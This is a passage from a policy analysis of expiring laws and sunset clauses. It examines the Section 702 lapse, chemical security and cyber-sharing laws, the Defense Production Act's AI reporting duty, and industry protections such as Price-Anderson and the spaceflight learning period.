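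An inspector general's report in 2025 then found that the count was incomplete, because FBI staff had been using a filter to pick out people who had communicated with a surveillance target and the bureau hadn't recorded this as searching. Gerstell says most of these searches would probably have followed the rules, but acknowledges that nobody has the data to be sure. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, who wants a warrant requirement, says of the benefits of the 2024 law, "I don't think we know". The review found a serious gap in the evidence, but Congress still had to decide, without the missing numbers, whether to renew the law.

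### The lapse of June 2026

When the 2026 deadline arrived, the House and Senate were still arguing about warrants. On 18 April, they extended the deadline by ten days (Digital Policy Alert, *Congress extended Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal with new oversight and criminal penalties for abuse, but without a warrant requirement. The Senate declined to take it up and proposed a 45-day extension instead (The Washington Times, 2026).

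Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, at first objected to the extension. He let it pass after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to ask the government to release a recent court ruling that had raised concerns about the filtering tools. Wyden expected to see the ruling within 15 days, but by late June it apparently still hadn't been released, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In that negotiation, the expiry date gave him enough leverage to get a letter sent asking for the ruling, but not to get the ruling itself in time.

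Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. The immediate cause was a dispute over an appointment, which had little to do with how well the law worked. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since he announced the choice. Lawmakers who distrust the person in charge of a surveillance power have a sensible reason to withhold it, but no inspector general's report on FBI searches could have resolved that objection.

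Surveillance continued after the lapse because the court had approved the programme in March 2026 for a year, and Congress had written the law so that existing approvals would outlast it. Companies still had to hand over communications (Michigan Public, 2026). The lapse will take full effect in March 2027, when the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. Two Republican committee chairs had already asked the administration to consider drafting an executive order to fill the gap.

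By 20 November, Congress still hadn't renewed the law. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before newly elected members arrived in January. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta thought the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, and Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. Each side was trying to choose which Congress would conduct the review, since the two might reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

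Section 702 gives some support to the claim that deadlines lead to corrections. The Congressional Research Service says that Congress has generally made its changes to the section when renewing it. Congress might have made some of the same changes without a deadline, since it has also amended the permanent parts of the surveillance act many times. But the intelligence agencies wanted Section 702 renewed, which gave their critics a chance to ask for something in return.

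### Too many dates at once

Texas reviews an average of 22 agencies every two years. Australia uses expiry dates on a much larger scale. Under its Legislation Act 2003, most regulations and similar rules made by ministers and agencies expire after about ten years unless the government remakes them. Departments usually review their own rules, but they know the expiry dates years ahead. The attorney-general can also postpone an expiry or align the dates of related rules so that officials can review them together.

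Britain tried something similar in little more than a year. In September 2022 the government introduced a bill under which thousands of laws inherited from the European Union would have expired at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. Officials were still finding more of these laws months later. In May 2023 the government abandoned the general expiry date and listed about 600 laws to repeal instead. Kemi Badenoch, the minister responsible, explained that departments had been concentrating on which laws to preserve rather than how to reform them. If a missed deadline could accidentally remove a food safety rule, an official's safest choice is to keep every law and review it later.

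Many spending deadlines in the US Congress have the opposite problem, because missing them has almost no effect. Congress normally authorises a programme in one law and funds it in another. The first law often limits the authorisation to a few years, but Congress can keep funding the programme after the authorisation expires. In 2024, by the Congressional Budget Office's count, Congress provided more than $500 billion for programmes whose authorisations had expired. The biggest was veterans' health care, whose authorisation had run out in 1998. No legislator expects veterans' hospitals to close because of that date, so it puts no pressure on anyone to review them.

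### Evidence that could change a vote

Even a legislature with enough staff and few deadlines needs good evidence to learn whether a rule works. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has studied experimental legislation, in which lawmakers apply a rule to a limited group or area for a set time, then evaluate the results before deciding whether to extend it. If the rule covers some companies but not other similar ones, reviewers can compare the two groups. An ordinary sunset clause sets an expiry date without creating a comparison group.

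In the arguments about FBI searches, nobody could say how much the 2024 law had achieved, because everyone became subject to the new rules at about the same time and the FBI was changing its own practices anyway. A federal AI law would have the same weakness if it covered every leading developer from the same date. Reviewers would then have no similar companies outside the law to compare them with. They could still learn, for example, whether auditors had found problems that developers had missed, but only if somebody had recorded this from the start.

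Reviewers also need lawmakers to care about what they find. A Texas agency has good reason to cooperate with the commission's staff, because the legislature has closed agencies before and the agency can't continue for more than a year without a new law. Surveillance under Section 702 was protected for about nine months after the expiry date. This prevented a sudden loss of intelligence in June, but it also meant Congress could leave the dispute about warrants unresolved for months while surveillance continued much as before.

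## What happens when a security or safety law lapses?

On 26 July 2023 Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a Senate vote on renewing the federal security rules for chemical plants. The House had passed the renewal by 409 votes to 1. The rules expired on 28 July, and more than three years later Congress still hasn't restored them.

A company that loses a tax credit notices immediately and complains, but when a safety law lapses, companies may save money and the people it protected may never learn that anything has changed. The effects of the lapse depend on what companies keep doing voluntarily and on whether officials can continue their work under another law.

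### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, introduced in 2007, were meant to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists. Companies had to tell the government if a site held more than a set amount of certain chemicals. If officials judged the site high-risk, its owner had to write a security plan that covered fences, staff checks and incident reporting, among other things. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, approved the plans and sent inspectors.

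Paul objected that the programme burdened businesses and kept new ones out of the industry. He added that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, had found that much of it duplicated other agencies' work. His account of GAO's findings was only partly right. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), GAO compared the programme with eight others and found some overlapping requirements in six of them. It also found possible gaps, because the law left some facilities out.

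Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* quotes Paul's prediction that "nobody will notice" the end of the standards. He argued that companies had had twenty years to secure their sites and would not tear down their fences.

When the law expired, CISA suspended inspections and enforcement, and companies no longer had to follow their security plans or report their chemicals. Four months later Kelly Murray (2023), the CISA official in charge of chemical security, reported in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the agency had screened more than 40,000 sites and identified 3,200 as high-risk. Before the lapse, it was making about 160 inspections a month, finding security gaps in more than a third of them, and checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist. At those rates, CISA would by now have made about 6,400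 more inspections and checked about 360,000 more names.

These figures measure activity, and the danger added by the lapse is much harder to estimate. Murray thought that CISA would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist in the first four months. But she wrote that the vetting had found "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties since it began at the end of 2015. If the true number was close to ten, CISA found about one such person every nine months, and a four-month gap would more likely than not have missed nobody. Her estimate could still be right if CISA was vetting many more people in 2023 than in earlier years. Even a low rate isn't very reassuring, because one missed person could do enormous harm at a site like these.

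Paul was probably right that companies would keep their fences. The Congressional Research Service also expected that they might leave barriers and lights in place, but it pointed out that these need trained staff to watch them and respond, and that companies could stop paying for the staff. Companies could also continue ordinary background checks, but they can't search the terrorist watchlist themselves, so that part of the vetting stopped everywhere, including at companies that wanted to keep it.

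Some of the regulated companies wanted the whole programme back. Their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, surveyed its members in January 2024 and campaigned for renewal. Its report, *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism*, uses government data to credit the programme with a 60 percent increase in security measures at regulated sites. One reason for the companies' support is that they had already paid for their security plans, and a lapse lets newer competitors avoid the same expense. Murray adds that a steady programme let companies set their security budgets years in advance.

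There is little direct evidence about how well companies have kept up their security since 2023, because the lapse ended CISA's inspections. After that, CISA could visit only sites that asked for help through ChemLock, a voluntary programme, and a company that has dismissed its guards is unlikely to ask. The lapse therefore also removed the best way to test Paul's prediction.

The voluntary help has shrunk as well. In January 2026 the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News discussed the administration's plan to eliminate ChemLock. In September, GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) recommended that the department offer companies voluntary staff vetting, after CISA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the lack of vetting was a key security challenge. Officials also reported that staff cuts in 2025 had forced CISA to reduce or end services set up under the old programme.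 According to a summary by Legis1, CISA was still exploring in May 2026 whether its general responsibility for the chemical industry's security would let it fill the gap.

We can't blame the lapse for all of this, since the staff cuts were a separate decision. But an agency legally required to inspect 3,200 sites would have had a better argument for keeping its inspectors.

### Sharing data about cyberattacks

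Two years after he blocked the chemical rules, Paul was chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee and was holding up the renewal of a very different law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies from some kinds of legal liability, including under antitrust law, when they share details of cyberattacks with the government or each other, but it doesn't require them to do anything. Details such as an attacker's internet address can help other companies block the same attacker.

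The Act expired on 30 September 2025, at the end of its first ten years. Sharing remained legal, but companies' lawyers could no longer count on the Act's protection. Congress revived the Act in November for about two months. It lapsed again on 30 January 2026, and four days later President Trump signed a law reviving it until the end of September, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). A stopgap spending law in September extended it again, to 11 December 2026.

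The February law was retroactive, according to the legal commentary *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so it covered data that companies had shared during the gap. This helped the companies that had taken that risk, but, like a retroactive tax credit, it came too late to persuade others to do the same.

Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul will support a long renewal only if Congress also bans officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is angry about how the agency CISA dealt with those companies under President Biden, which has little to do with how well the Act works. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee, accuses him of confusing the agency with the Act, which has the same initials. Almost everyone else involved, including the Trump administration's cyber officials, wants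 a long renewal, but the expiry date gives Paul the leverage to hold out for his speech provision.

The reported effects on sharing are modest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat data, told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change". But he thought the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more. His members joined to share data, so they are probably among the last companies that would stop. Companies that used to share informally would be more likely to stop, and nobody has published a count of them.

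Short extensions may do little to bring such companies back. When Congress revived the Act in November 2025, Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that businesses that had stopped sharing might not restart with another expiry date so close. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine similarly wrote in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that the run of short renewals and lapses made it difficult for companies to plan. A company has to write policies, train staff and set up secure systems before it can share data routinely, which is a lot of work for a protection that may last ten weeks.

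Daniel noticed other changes in the year after the first lapse, including fewer alerts from CISA, which he attributed to cuts in federal staff and funding. As with chemical security, the lapse and the cuts happened at about the same time, so a fall in sharing over that year would be weak evidence of the lapse's own effect.

Several proposals in Congress would renew the Act for longer. Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend it through fiscal 2035, and a House committee unanimously approved another. The June 2026 AI draft would also have extended the Act through fiscal 2035, about three times as long as most of the draft's AI provisions would have lasted. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. They argued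 that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders need to share data more quickly. The House version of the bill includes the renewal, but the Senate version doesn't.

The repeated deadlines haven't led Congress to update the Act, even though its supporters can point to parts that need fixing. Daniel wants it to define attacks on AI systems more clearly, including distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. He suggested a medium-length renewal of the current text to give lawmakers time to make such changes.

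As of early December 2026, another short extension looks most likely. The Act will expire on 11 December, the same day as most of the government's funding. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that lawmakers expected another stopgap spending law lasting until February or March. If Congress attaches an extension of the Act to that law, as it has before, companies will have a few more months of protection before a new Congress takes up the same argument.

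### Export controls under emergency powers

Sometimes a law lapses and the government continues almost exactly as before. The United States requires licences to export many goods and technologies with military uses. From 1979, the Export Administration Act governed those licences, until Congress let it expire in August 1994. Congress revived it in November 2000, but it expired again the following August. Each time, the president declared a national emergency and used a 1977 law on emergency economic powers to keep the licensing rules in force, so exporters kept applying to the same department for the same licences.

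The emergency law was a poor substitute in some ways. It allowed much smaller fines for breaking national security controls than the lapsed Act had, until Congress raised them in 2007. But it worked well enough that Congress had little reason to replace the Act quickly. The Senate passed a replacement in September 2001 by 85 votes to 14, but the House never voted on it. Congress passed a new export control law in 2018, without an expiry date.

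The Act's expiry left Congress with less say over export controls for more than two decades, because a president can renew a national emergency every year without a vote in Congress. Anyone who proposes an expiry date to make the president return to Congress for permission should first find out which other powers the president could use. Export controls now extend to AI, as in the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

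Chemical security had no such backup. Officials can use an emergency law about trade and finance to stop a shipment at the border, but the law doesn't obviously let them inspect a fertiliser plant in Ohio or require its owner to keep a security plan. This seems to be a large part of why the chemical security lapse ended a national programme while the other lapse changed so little.

### The Defense Production Act and the AI reporting duty

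The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other work, pay them to expand production, and demand information from them. Most of the act has always had an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years.

One of those lapses ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so it covered the whole of the Gulf War. The government needed priority for military supplies but had lost its usual power to demand it. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush signed an order that relied on older laws instead, including the one that governs the military draft.

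The Defense Production Act lapsed again on 30 September 2025, the same day as the cyber law. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* predicted that the loss of the power to issue priority ratings would affect government contractors most widely. Some provisions stayed in force because Congress had exempted them from the expiry date. Inside Government Contracts notes that these include the reviews of foreign investment.

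Congress revived the Act in November 2025 until 30 January 2026, then used the annual defence bill to extend it to 30 September. Unlike the cyber law, the Act therefore did not lapse a second time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August text for the latest stopgap, moved the date again, to 11 December.

Congress is discussing a more thorough renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and let the president demand priority for defence orders only after declaring an emergency or disaster. The bill would also require agencies to report on how they plan to use the Act. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Supporters of expiry dates hope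 for this kind of revision, but so far Congress has only postponed the Act's expiry.

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's power to demand information from AI developers. Companies had to notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure that Obernolte and Trahan later used. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter.

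This duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The department had not finished the rule, and the Defense Production Act had more than eight months left to run. If Trump had kept the order, the duty would have lost its legal basis for about six weeks that autumn, because Congress had not exempted the Act's information-gathering power from expiry.

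It is difficult to tell what the reporting duty in Biden's order changed. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with a government institute after Trump revoked the order, but their August 2024 agreements to let the institute test their models were voluntary and separate from the order. Both companies had also published safety test results before the order, so neither practice is good evidence that the duty had a lasting effect. The revocation did end the government's power to require information from every developer above the order's threshold, including unwilling ones.

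Governments can therefore use powers from other laws to fill the gap when a law lapses, but a duty based on those powers may be even less secure than an expiring law. The president can end it at any time by signing an order.

### The assault weapons ban

When a law expires, researchers can in principle compare the years with and without it, but the US ban on assault weapons shows that they may learn little. The ban began in September 1994 and was due to end after ten years. It stopped companies from making certain semi-automatic guns for civilians, and from making magazines that held more than ten rounds. In March 2004 the Senate voted to add a renewal to a bill that protected gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against the bill, and the Senate rejected the amended version. House leaders didn't hold a vote on renewing the ban, and it expired that September.

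The ban exempted guns and magazines that already existed. Americans owned about 1.5 million assault weapons when it began, and manufacturers had increased production while Congress was debating it. Owners could keep and resell all of these. The exemption also allowed importers to bring in millions of older magazines from abroad.

The criminologist Christopher Koper and his colleagues evaluated the assault weapons ban for the Justice Department's research institute in 2004. Before the ban, criminals used assault weapons in only about 2 to 8 percent of gun crimes. That share fell by 17 to 72 percent in the cities they studied. But they found no clear fall in the use of large magazines, which were involved in far more crimes and they thought mattered more. They warned that it was too early to judge the ban's effect on gun violence, because the stock of weapons and magazines made before the ban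 would take years to run down, and that any effect might be too small to measure reliably.

Ten years was too short to show what the ban could achieve, even though police record thousands of gun crimes every year. Later studies comparing mass shootings during and after the ban disagree, and these shootings are rare enough that a few can change the result. The effect of a rule meant to prevent AI catastrophes would be even harder to measure. Such a rule might also face the same problem with existing stock, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

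Gun makers also showed how quickly companies will drop a practice that reduces their sales. During the ban, they sold rifles modified to remove the forbidden features, such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. They brought those features back once the law expired.

### Old participants and newcomers

When a security or safety law lapses, as when a subsidy expires, companies are more likely to keep measures that cost little to continue, such as a fence or an existing system for sharing threat data, than guards they must pay every month. However, they can't provide watchlist checks or legal protection for themselves.

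A long lapse is also harder to reverse than a short one. After six weeks, an agency usually still has its staff and systems. The chemical rules lapsed three years ago, and since then CISA has lost inspectors and no longer has an accurate record of where the dangerous chemicals are. If Congress restored the rules now, the agency would have to rebuild much of the programme before it could enforce them.

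The largest effect may be on companies that had not had to comply before the lapse. Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites acquired chemicals needing closer security in the first four months after it. If that rate has continued, there are now about 2,000 such sites, compared with the 3,200 high-risk sites that CISA had identified before the lapse. The new sites' owners have never had to write a federal security plan, so they have no established compliance practices to continue. Daniel had a similar impression of the cyber law, that existing members carried on but organisations that might otherwise have started did not.

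After a security law lapses, a survey of the companies it used to regulate could show excellent voluntary compliance even as the share of dangerous sites with any security plan fell every year, because the survey would leave out companies the law never covered. The leading companies in frontier AI can change within a few years. If a duty to publish risk plans lapsed, today's leading developers might well keep publishing them, while a company that crossed the old threshold a year later would never have hired anyone to write one.

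## Do temporary protections for an industry end on time?

In 1957 Congress capped what nuclear power companies would have to pay after an accident. The cap was meant to last ten years, but Congress has kept extending it, and in 2024 added another forty years. Three other well-known temporary protections have also lasted past their original end dates.

| Protection | First term | Current end date |
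|---|---|---|
| Limit on nuclear accident liability | 10 years from 1957 | 31 December 2065 |
| Ban on state taxes on internet access | 3 years from 1998 | None |
| Federal backing for terrorism insurance | 3 years from 2002 | 31 December 2027 |
| Ban on most safety rules for people on commercial spacecraft | 8 years from 2004 | 1 January 2028 |

These protections spare companies a tax, a set of safety rules or part of the cost of a disaster, so they resemble a temporary override of state AI laws more than expiring subsidies do. As with other expiring laws, what Congress learned or got in return matters more than how often it renewed them.

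### Internet access taxes

Supporters of overriding state AI laws often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), which opposes the idea. Congress passed the act in 1998 to stop states and cities from taxing internet access, or taxing online purchases more heavily than the same purchases in a shop. A "grandfather clause" let the thirteen states that already taxed internet access continue.

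The act also set up a commission to study how governments should tax online commerce. The commission reported in 2000, but its members couldn't reach the two-thirds majority they needed to make formal recommendations. Congress extended the ban anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* records eight extensions before Congress made the ban permanent.

| When Congress acted | New end date | Main changes |
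|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | 1 November 2003 | None |
| December 2004 | 1 November 2007 | Banned taxes on DSL broadband, allowed taxes on internet phone calls |
| October 2007 | 1 November 2014 | States that had dropped their old taxes lost the right to bring them back |
| September 2014 | 11 December 2014 | None |
| December 2014 | 1 October 2015 | None |
| September 2015 | 11 December 2015 | None |
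| 11 December 2015 | 22 December 2015 | None |
| 18 December 2015 | 1 October 2016 | None |
| February 2016 | None (permanent) | Remaining state taxes to end by 30 June 2020 |

The 2004 renewal changed the definition of internet access to include DSL, a type of broadband that runs over telephone lines, because some states had begun taxing it as a telephone service outside the ban. But this correction came late. The ban had lapsed 13 months earlier, and Congress had to backdate the renewal. The last five extensions only prolonged the ban.

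In the 2004 renewal, Congress also ordered a GAO study of the ban's effects. The grandfather clause made the study easier because researchers could compare states that taxed internet access with states that didn't. In 2006 GAO found that the taxes had at most a weak effect on whether households bought broadband. This gave little support to a ban meant to help the internet spread. Congress still extended it the next year for seven years, the longest extension it ever received.

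The Congressional Research Service's history of the renewals mentions no new duties for internet providers, but some states had to give up revenue. In 2016, seven states still taxed internet access and together collected about $563 million a year. The law that made the ban on these taxes permanent gave them four more years to stop, and Congress did not extend that deadline. The 1998 act had temporarily protected both companies and the revenue of some states, but only the states' protection ended.

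Alvarez argues that the act is a poor model for the ten-year halt to state AI laws that some members of Congress proposed in 2025. The act dealt with one well-defined activity, while the proposal covered almost any state law that restricted AI, including those already in force. The proposal would also have left researchers with no states to compare.

### Space passengers

In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches, from making most rules to protect the people on board. Supporters call this the "learning period". Companies must tell passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government hasn't certified the spacecraft. The FAA can still make rules to protect people on the ground, and it can regulate a design or practice that has caused or nearly caused a serious injury.

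The Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent* compares the arrangement to the early years of commercial aviation, when designers improved aircraft quickly and the industry developed its own standards before the government regulated it. The hope was that space companies would do the same.

The learning period for commercial human spaceflight was due to end in 2012. Congress extended it to October 2015, then by six months, and then to October 2023. After that, Congress extended it a few months at a time. A stopgap spending law in autumn 2023 moved the end date to January 2024 (SpaceRef, *FAA Extends Safety Regulations "Learning Period" for Commercial Human Spaceflight*). Later extensions moved it to March, to 11 May (Congressional Research Service, 2024) and to January 2025. Congress then used the annual defence bill to extend the period to 1 January 2028, the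 date given in the FAA's *Human Space Flight*.

Companies have learned from their flights, but there haven't been many. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 51 commercial missions with people on board by May 2025. Of these, 36 were suborbital, including a 2014 test flight in which an accident killed a crew member. The other 15 went into orbit and had no serious accidents, but 15 flights are too few to show that a spacecraft is safe. Even if the true risk of a serious accident were 18 percent per flight, there would be about a 5 percent chance of completing 15 flights without one.

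For comparison, NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to show by engineering analysis that the risk of losing a crew is no more than 1 in 270. Confirming that from experience with 95 percent confidence would take about 800 flights without a loss, or eighty years at ten flights a year. No learning period that Congress is likely to choose would be long enough to provide this evidence, so the decision to end one has to rest on other grounds.

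Industry standards were an obvious alternative test, but they have been slow to appear. In 2023 the FAA told Congress that work on them was "not as advanced as expected", and suggested that the lack of regulation may have been part of the reason. The research organisation RAND carried out an independent review that Congress had ordered in 2015. It didn't find that the ban itself had helped companies develop standards. RAND recommended letting the learning period end, and the FAA said it was ready.

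The companies disagreed. *Industry Calls for Extension of the FAA 'Learning Period' for Human Spaceflight* (Patton, 2023) reports that SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic asked a Senate subcommittee to extend the period. A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze designs before companies had found safer ones. The industry's advisory committee to the FAA thought that regulation should wait until flights were routine, which it said "could take decades". Companies and GAO also doubted that the FAA had enough staff.

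These concerns are reasonable, but most of them would apply equally well at the next deadline. Congress never defined what the industry had to achieve before the ban ended. In 2015 it asked the FAA for indicators of readiness, but RAND found that the ones the FAA listed were too vague to measure progress. Without a measurable test, each side could reach the conclusion it preferred about whether the industry was ready.

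Most of the requirements in the 2015 extension fell on the government, which had to write reports and pay for the RAND review. Congress then extended the learning period despite the review's advice, and the latest extension required no new reports. In April 2025 a committee of industry representatives and other experts found no "urgent need for a new safety framework", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). The FAA shut down its standing industry advisory committee the same year, so it now has no formal group to consult as the 2028 deadline approaches.

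The protection will also outlast its end date. The FAA had expected its final rules to take effect around April 2028 if the ban ended in January 2025. At that pace, if it starts work in January 2028, the rules would take effect in 2031. When an override of state AI laws ended, a state that had kept its laws could enforce them at once, but a state that had passed none would have to start from the beginning.

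So far the delay has done little visible harm, since no passenger has died. Passengers have also agreed to the risk, whereas someone harmed by an AI system during a halt to state laws might never have used the system or heard of it.

### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 shows how much a government can sometimes get in return for renewing a protection. Companies wouldn't build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. The act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, of which private insurance covered the first $60 million and the government promised to pay the other $500 million.

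*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces how Congress moved this cost to the industry. The table adds the 2024 extension to that history.

| Year | New end date | Main change in who pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1977 | Government's share to fall as private insurance grew |
| 1975 | 1987 | Each large reactor's owner to contribute up to $5 million after a major accident anywhere in the country |
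| 1988 | 2002 | Contribution raised to $63 million |
| 2003 | End of 2003 | None |
| 2005 | 2025 | Contribution raised to $95.8 million |
| 2024 | 2065 | More federal cover for accidents abroad |

The 1975 change made reactor owners insure each other. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, whose owners could owe a combined $400 million after an accident. Private insurance had grown to $160 million, which brought the total to the $560 million cap. The government no longer had to promise any money for an accident at a large reactor, though Congress could still choose to pay for damage above the cap.

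But the cap hadn't changed for 25 years. Inflation had reduced its value from about $5 billion to $1.5 billion in 2019 dollars, so the public was entitled to much less compensation than in 1957. The 1988 renewal reversed this by raising the owners' contributions, which totaled almost $7 billion across around 110 reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the current cap at about $16.3 billion, more than twice the original after adjusting for inflation.

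The expiry date probably contributed to the 1988 increase, because the industry wanted the act renewed and Congress could ask for something in return. It wasn't the only cause, since the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 had made lawmakers and the public more worried about nuclear power. The cap also rises without renewal, because the commission adjusts the contributions for inflation every five years.

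The expiration date was a weaker threat than it looked, because reactors that already had the government's protection kept it for as long as they operated. A lapse affected only new reactors. The government's authority to cover new commercial reactors lapsed for about a year from August 1987, but utilities had stopped ordering them years earlier and so had little to lose.

The private insurance market never grew enough to replace the act. Each site now needs $500 million of private insurance, which is less than the earlier $60 million after adjusting for inflation. Almost all compensation beyond that would come from reactor owners paying for each other's accidents. They would pay slowly, because the law limits each owner's contribution to $24.7 million per reactor per year.

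Critics call the cap a subsidy because a severe accident could cost much more than the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the offsite costs of the worst accidents at individual US plants, which ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. Supporters answer that victims can claim from a guaranteed fund and, after the most serious accidents, wouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Three Mile Island, the largest test so far, cost insurers only about $71 million, so the industry has never had to use its shared fund.

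In 2021 the draft report recommended renewing the Price-Anderson Act for only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider it as new types of reactor developed. Hanson (2021), the commission's chairman, mentioned only "modest changes" in the letter sent to Congress with the final version. Congress renewed the act for forty years. ExchangeMonitor's *Second minibus bill signed; has Price-Anderson extension; 2024 federal budgets set* (2024) reports that the extension passed in a package of spending bills and quadrupled the government's protection for companies in accidents abroad. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* that there was no hearing.

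The sponsors wanted certainty for the industry, according to *Capito, Carper Secure Key Nuclear Energy Extension in Funding Bill*, from the Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito. A nuclear plant takes years to build and runs for decades, so a long extension makes sense for investors. But Congress has also given up its regular chance to ask for more until most of the people who voted for the extension have retired.

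### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it, and some property developers struggled to borrow without the cover. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer it to businesses and committed the government to sharing the losses from a large attack. The arrangement was meant to last three years, as "a transitional period for the private markets to stabilize".

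Congress renewed the programme in 2005 for two years and in 2007 for seven. It lapsed at the end of 2014, after Senator Tom Coburn blocked a renewal because of a section on licensing insurance agents. Twelve days later, Congress revived it until the end of 2020. In December 2019, Congress extended it to the end of 2027.

Insurers would now pay much more of the cost of an attack. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in premiums for insurance the programme covers, and an attack causes $500 million in claims. In 2003 the insurer would have paid the first $70 million, which is 7 percent of its premiums, and 10 percent of the rest, or $113 million in total. Under the current terms, it would pay the first $200 million and 20 percent of the rest, or $260 million. The government would pay $240 million instead of $387 million, and could later recover some of that through a charge on insurance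 customers.

Only part of this increase came from renewals. The 2002 act had already scheduled a rise in the insurers' first payment from 7 to 15 percent of premiums. The 2005 renewal raised it to 20 percent and began to increase their share of the remaining losses, and the 2015 renewal increased that share further. The other two renewals changed neither figure, and the one in 2007 expanded the programme to cover attacks by Americans with no foreign connection.

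The difference seems to have depended on whether someone powerful could accept a lapse. In 2005 the Bush administration said it would support renewal only if Congress scaled the programme back. In 2014 leading House Republicans wanted to shrink it. In 2019 the programme had broad support and no comparable opponent. This fits the bargaining model described earlier, in which a veto player who doesn't much mind a lapse can demand a smaller programme.

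The renewals also haven't produced a private market that can operate without federal support. Businesses can buy terrorism insurance easily, but the law requires insurers to offer it. As the deadlines approached in 2005 and 2014, many insurers wrote policies that would have withdrawn or reduced the cover if the federal programme ended. They might have found ways to keep offering cover without the programme, but Congress has never let a lapse last long enough to show whether they could. The government paid no claims in the programme's first twenty years, so insurers have little experience to help them price the risk of a large attack.

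### Setting an end date for Section 230

Some lawmakers want to weaken Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act by giving it an expiry date. Congress passed it in 1996 without one. Section 230 generally protects online platforms from being sued over what their users post or for removing posts in good faith.

In May 2024 Representatives Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee responsible, proposed ending Section 230 on 31 December 2025. They said this would make technology companies work with Congress on a replacement over the next 18 months. Congress didn't pass their proposal, and Section 230 was still in force on that date. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. The bill does not appear to have passed into law in 2026.

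If Section 230 had an end date, platforms and their allies could no longer keep it just by blocking every reform. But they can try to block the bill that sets the date. Setting an end date depends on finding a majority that wants to end the current law but can't agree on a new one. Such a majority may exist, since many Republicans think platforms remove too much content and many Democrats think they remove too little.

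The same disagreement could prevent a replacement. Ordinary liability law would then apply, and courts had only begun to apply it to online services before 1996. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe wasn't responsible for statements it hadn't reviewed. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. If courts ruled the same way again, some platforms might stop moderating and others might remove anything risky. Large companies could afford the lawsuits more easily than small forums, so the companies with the least influence over the talks would have the most to fear from the deadline.

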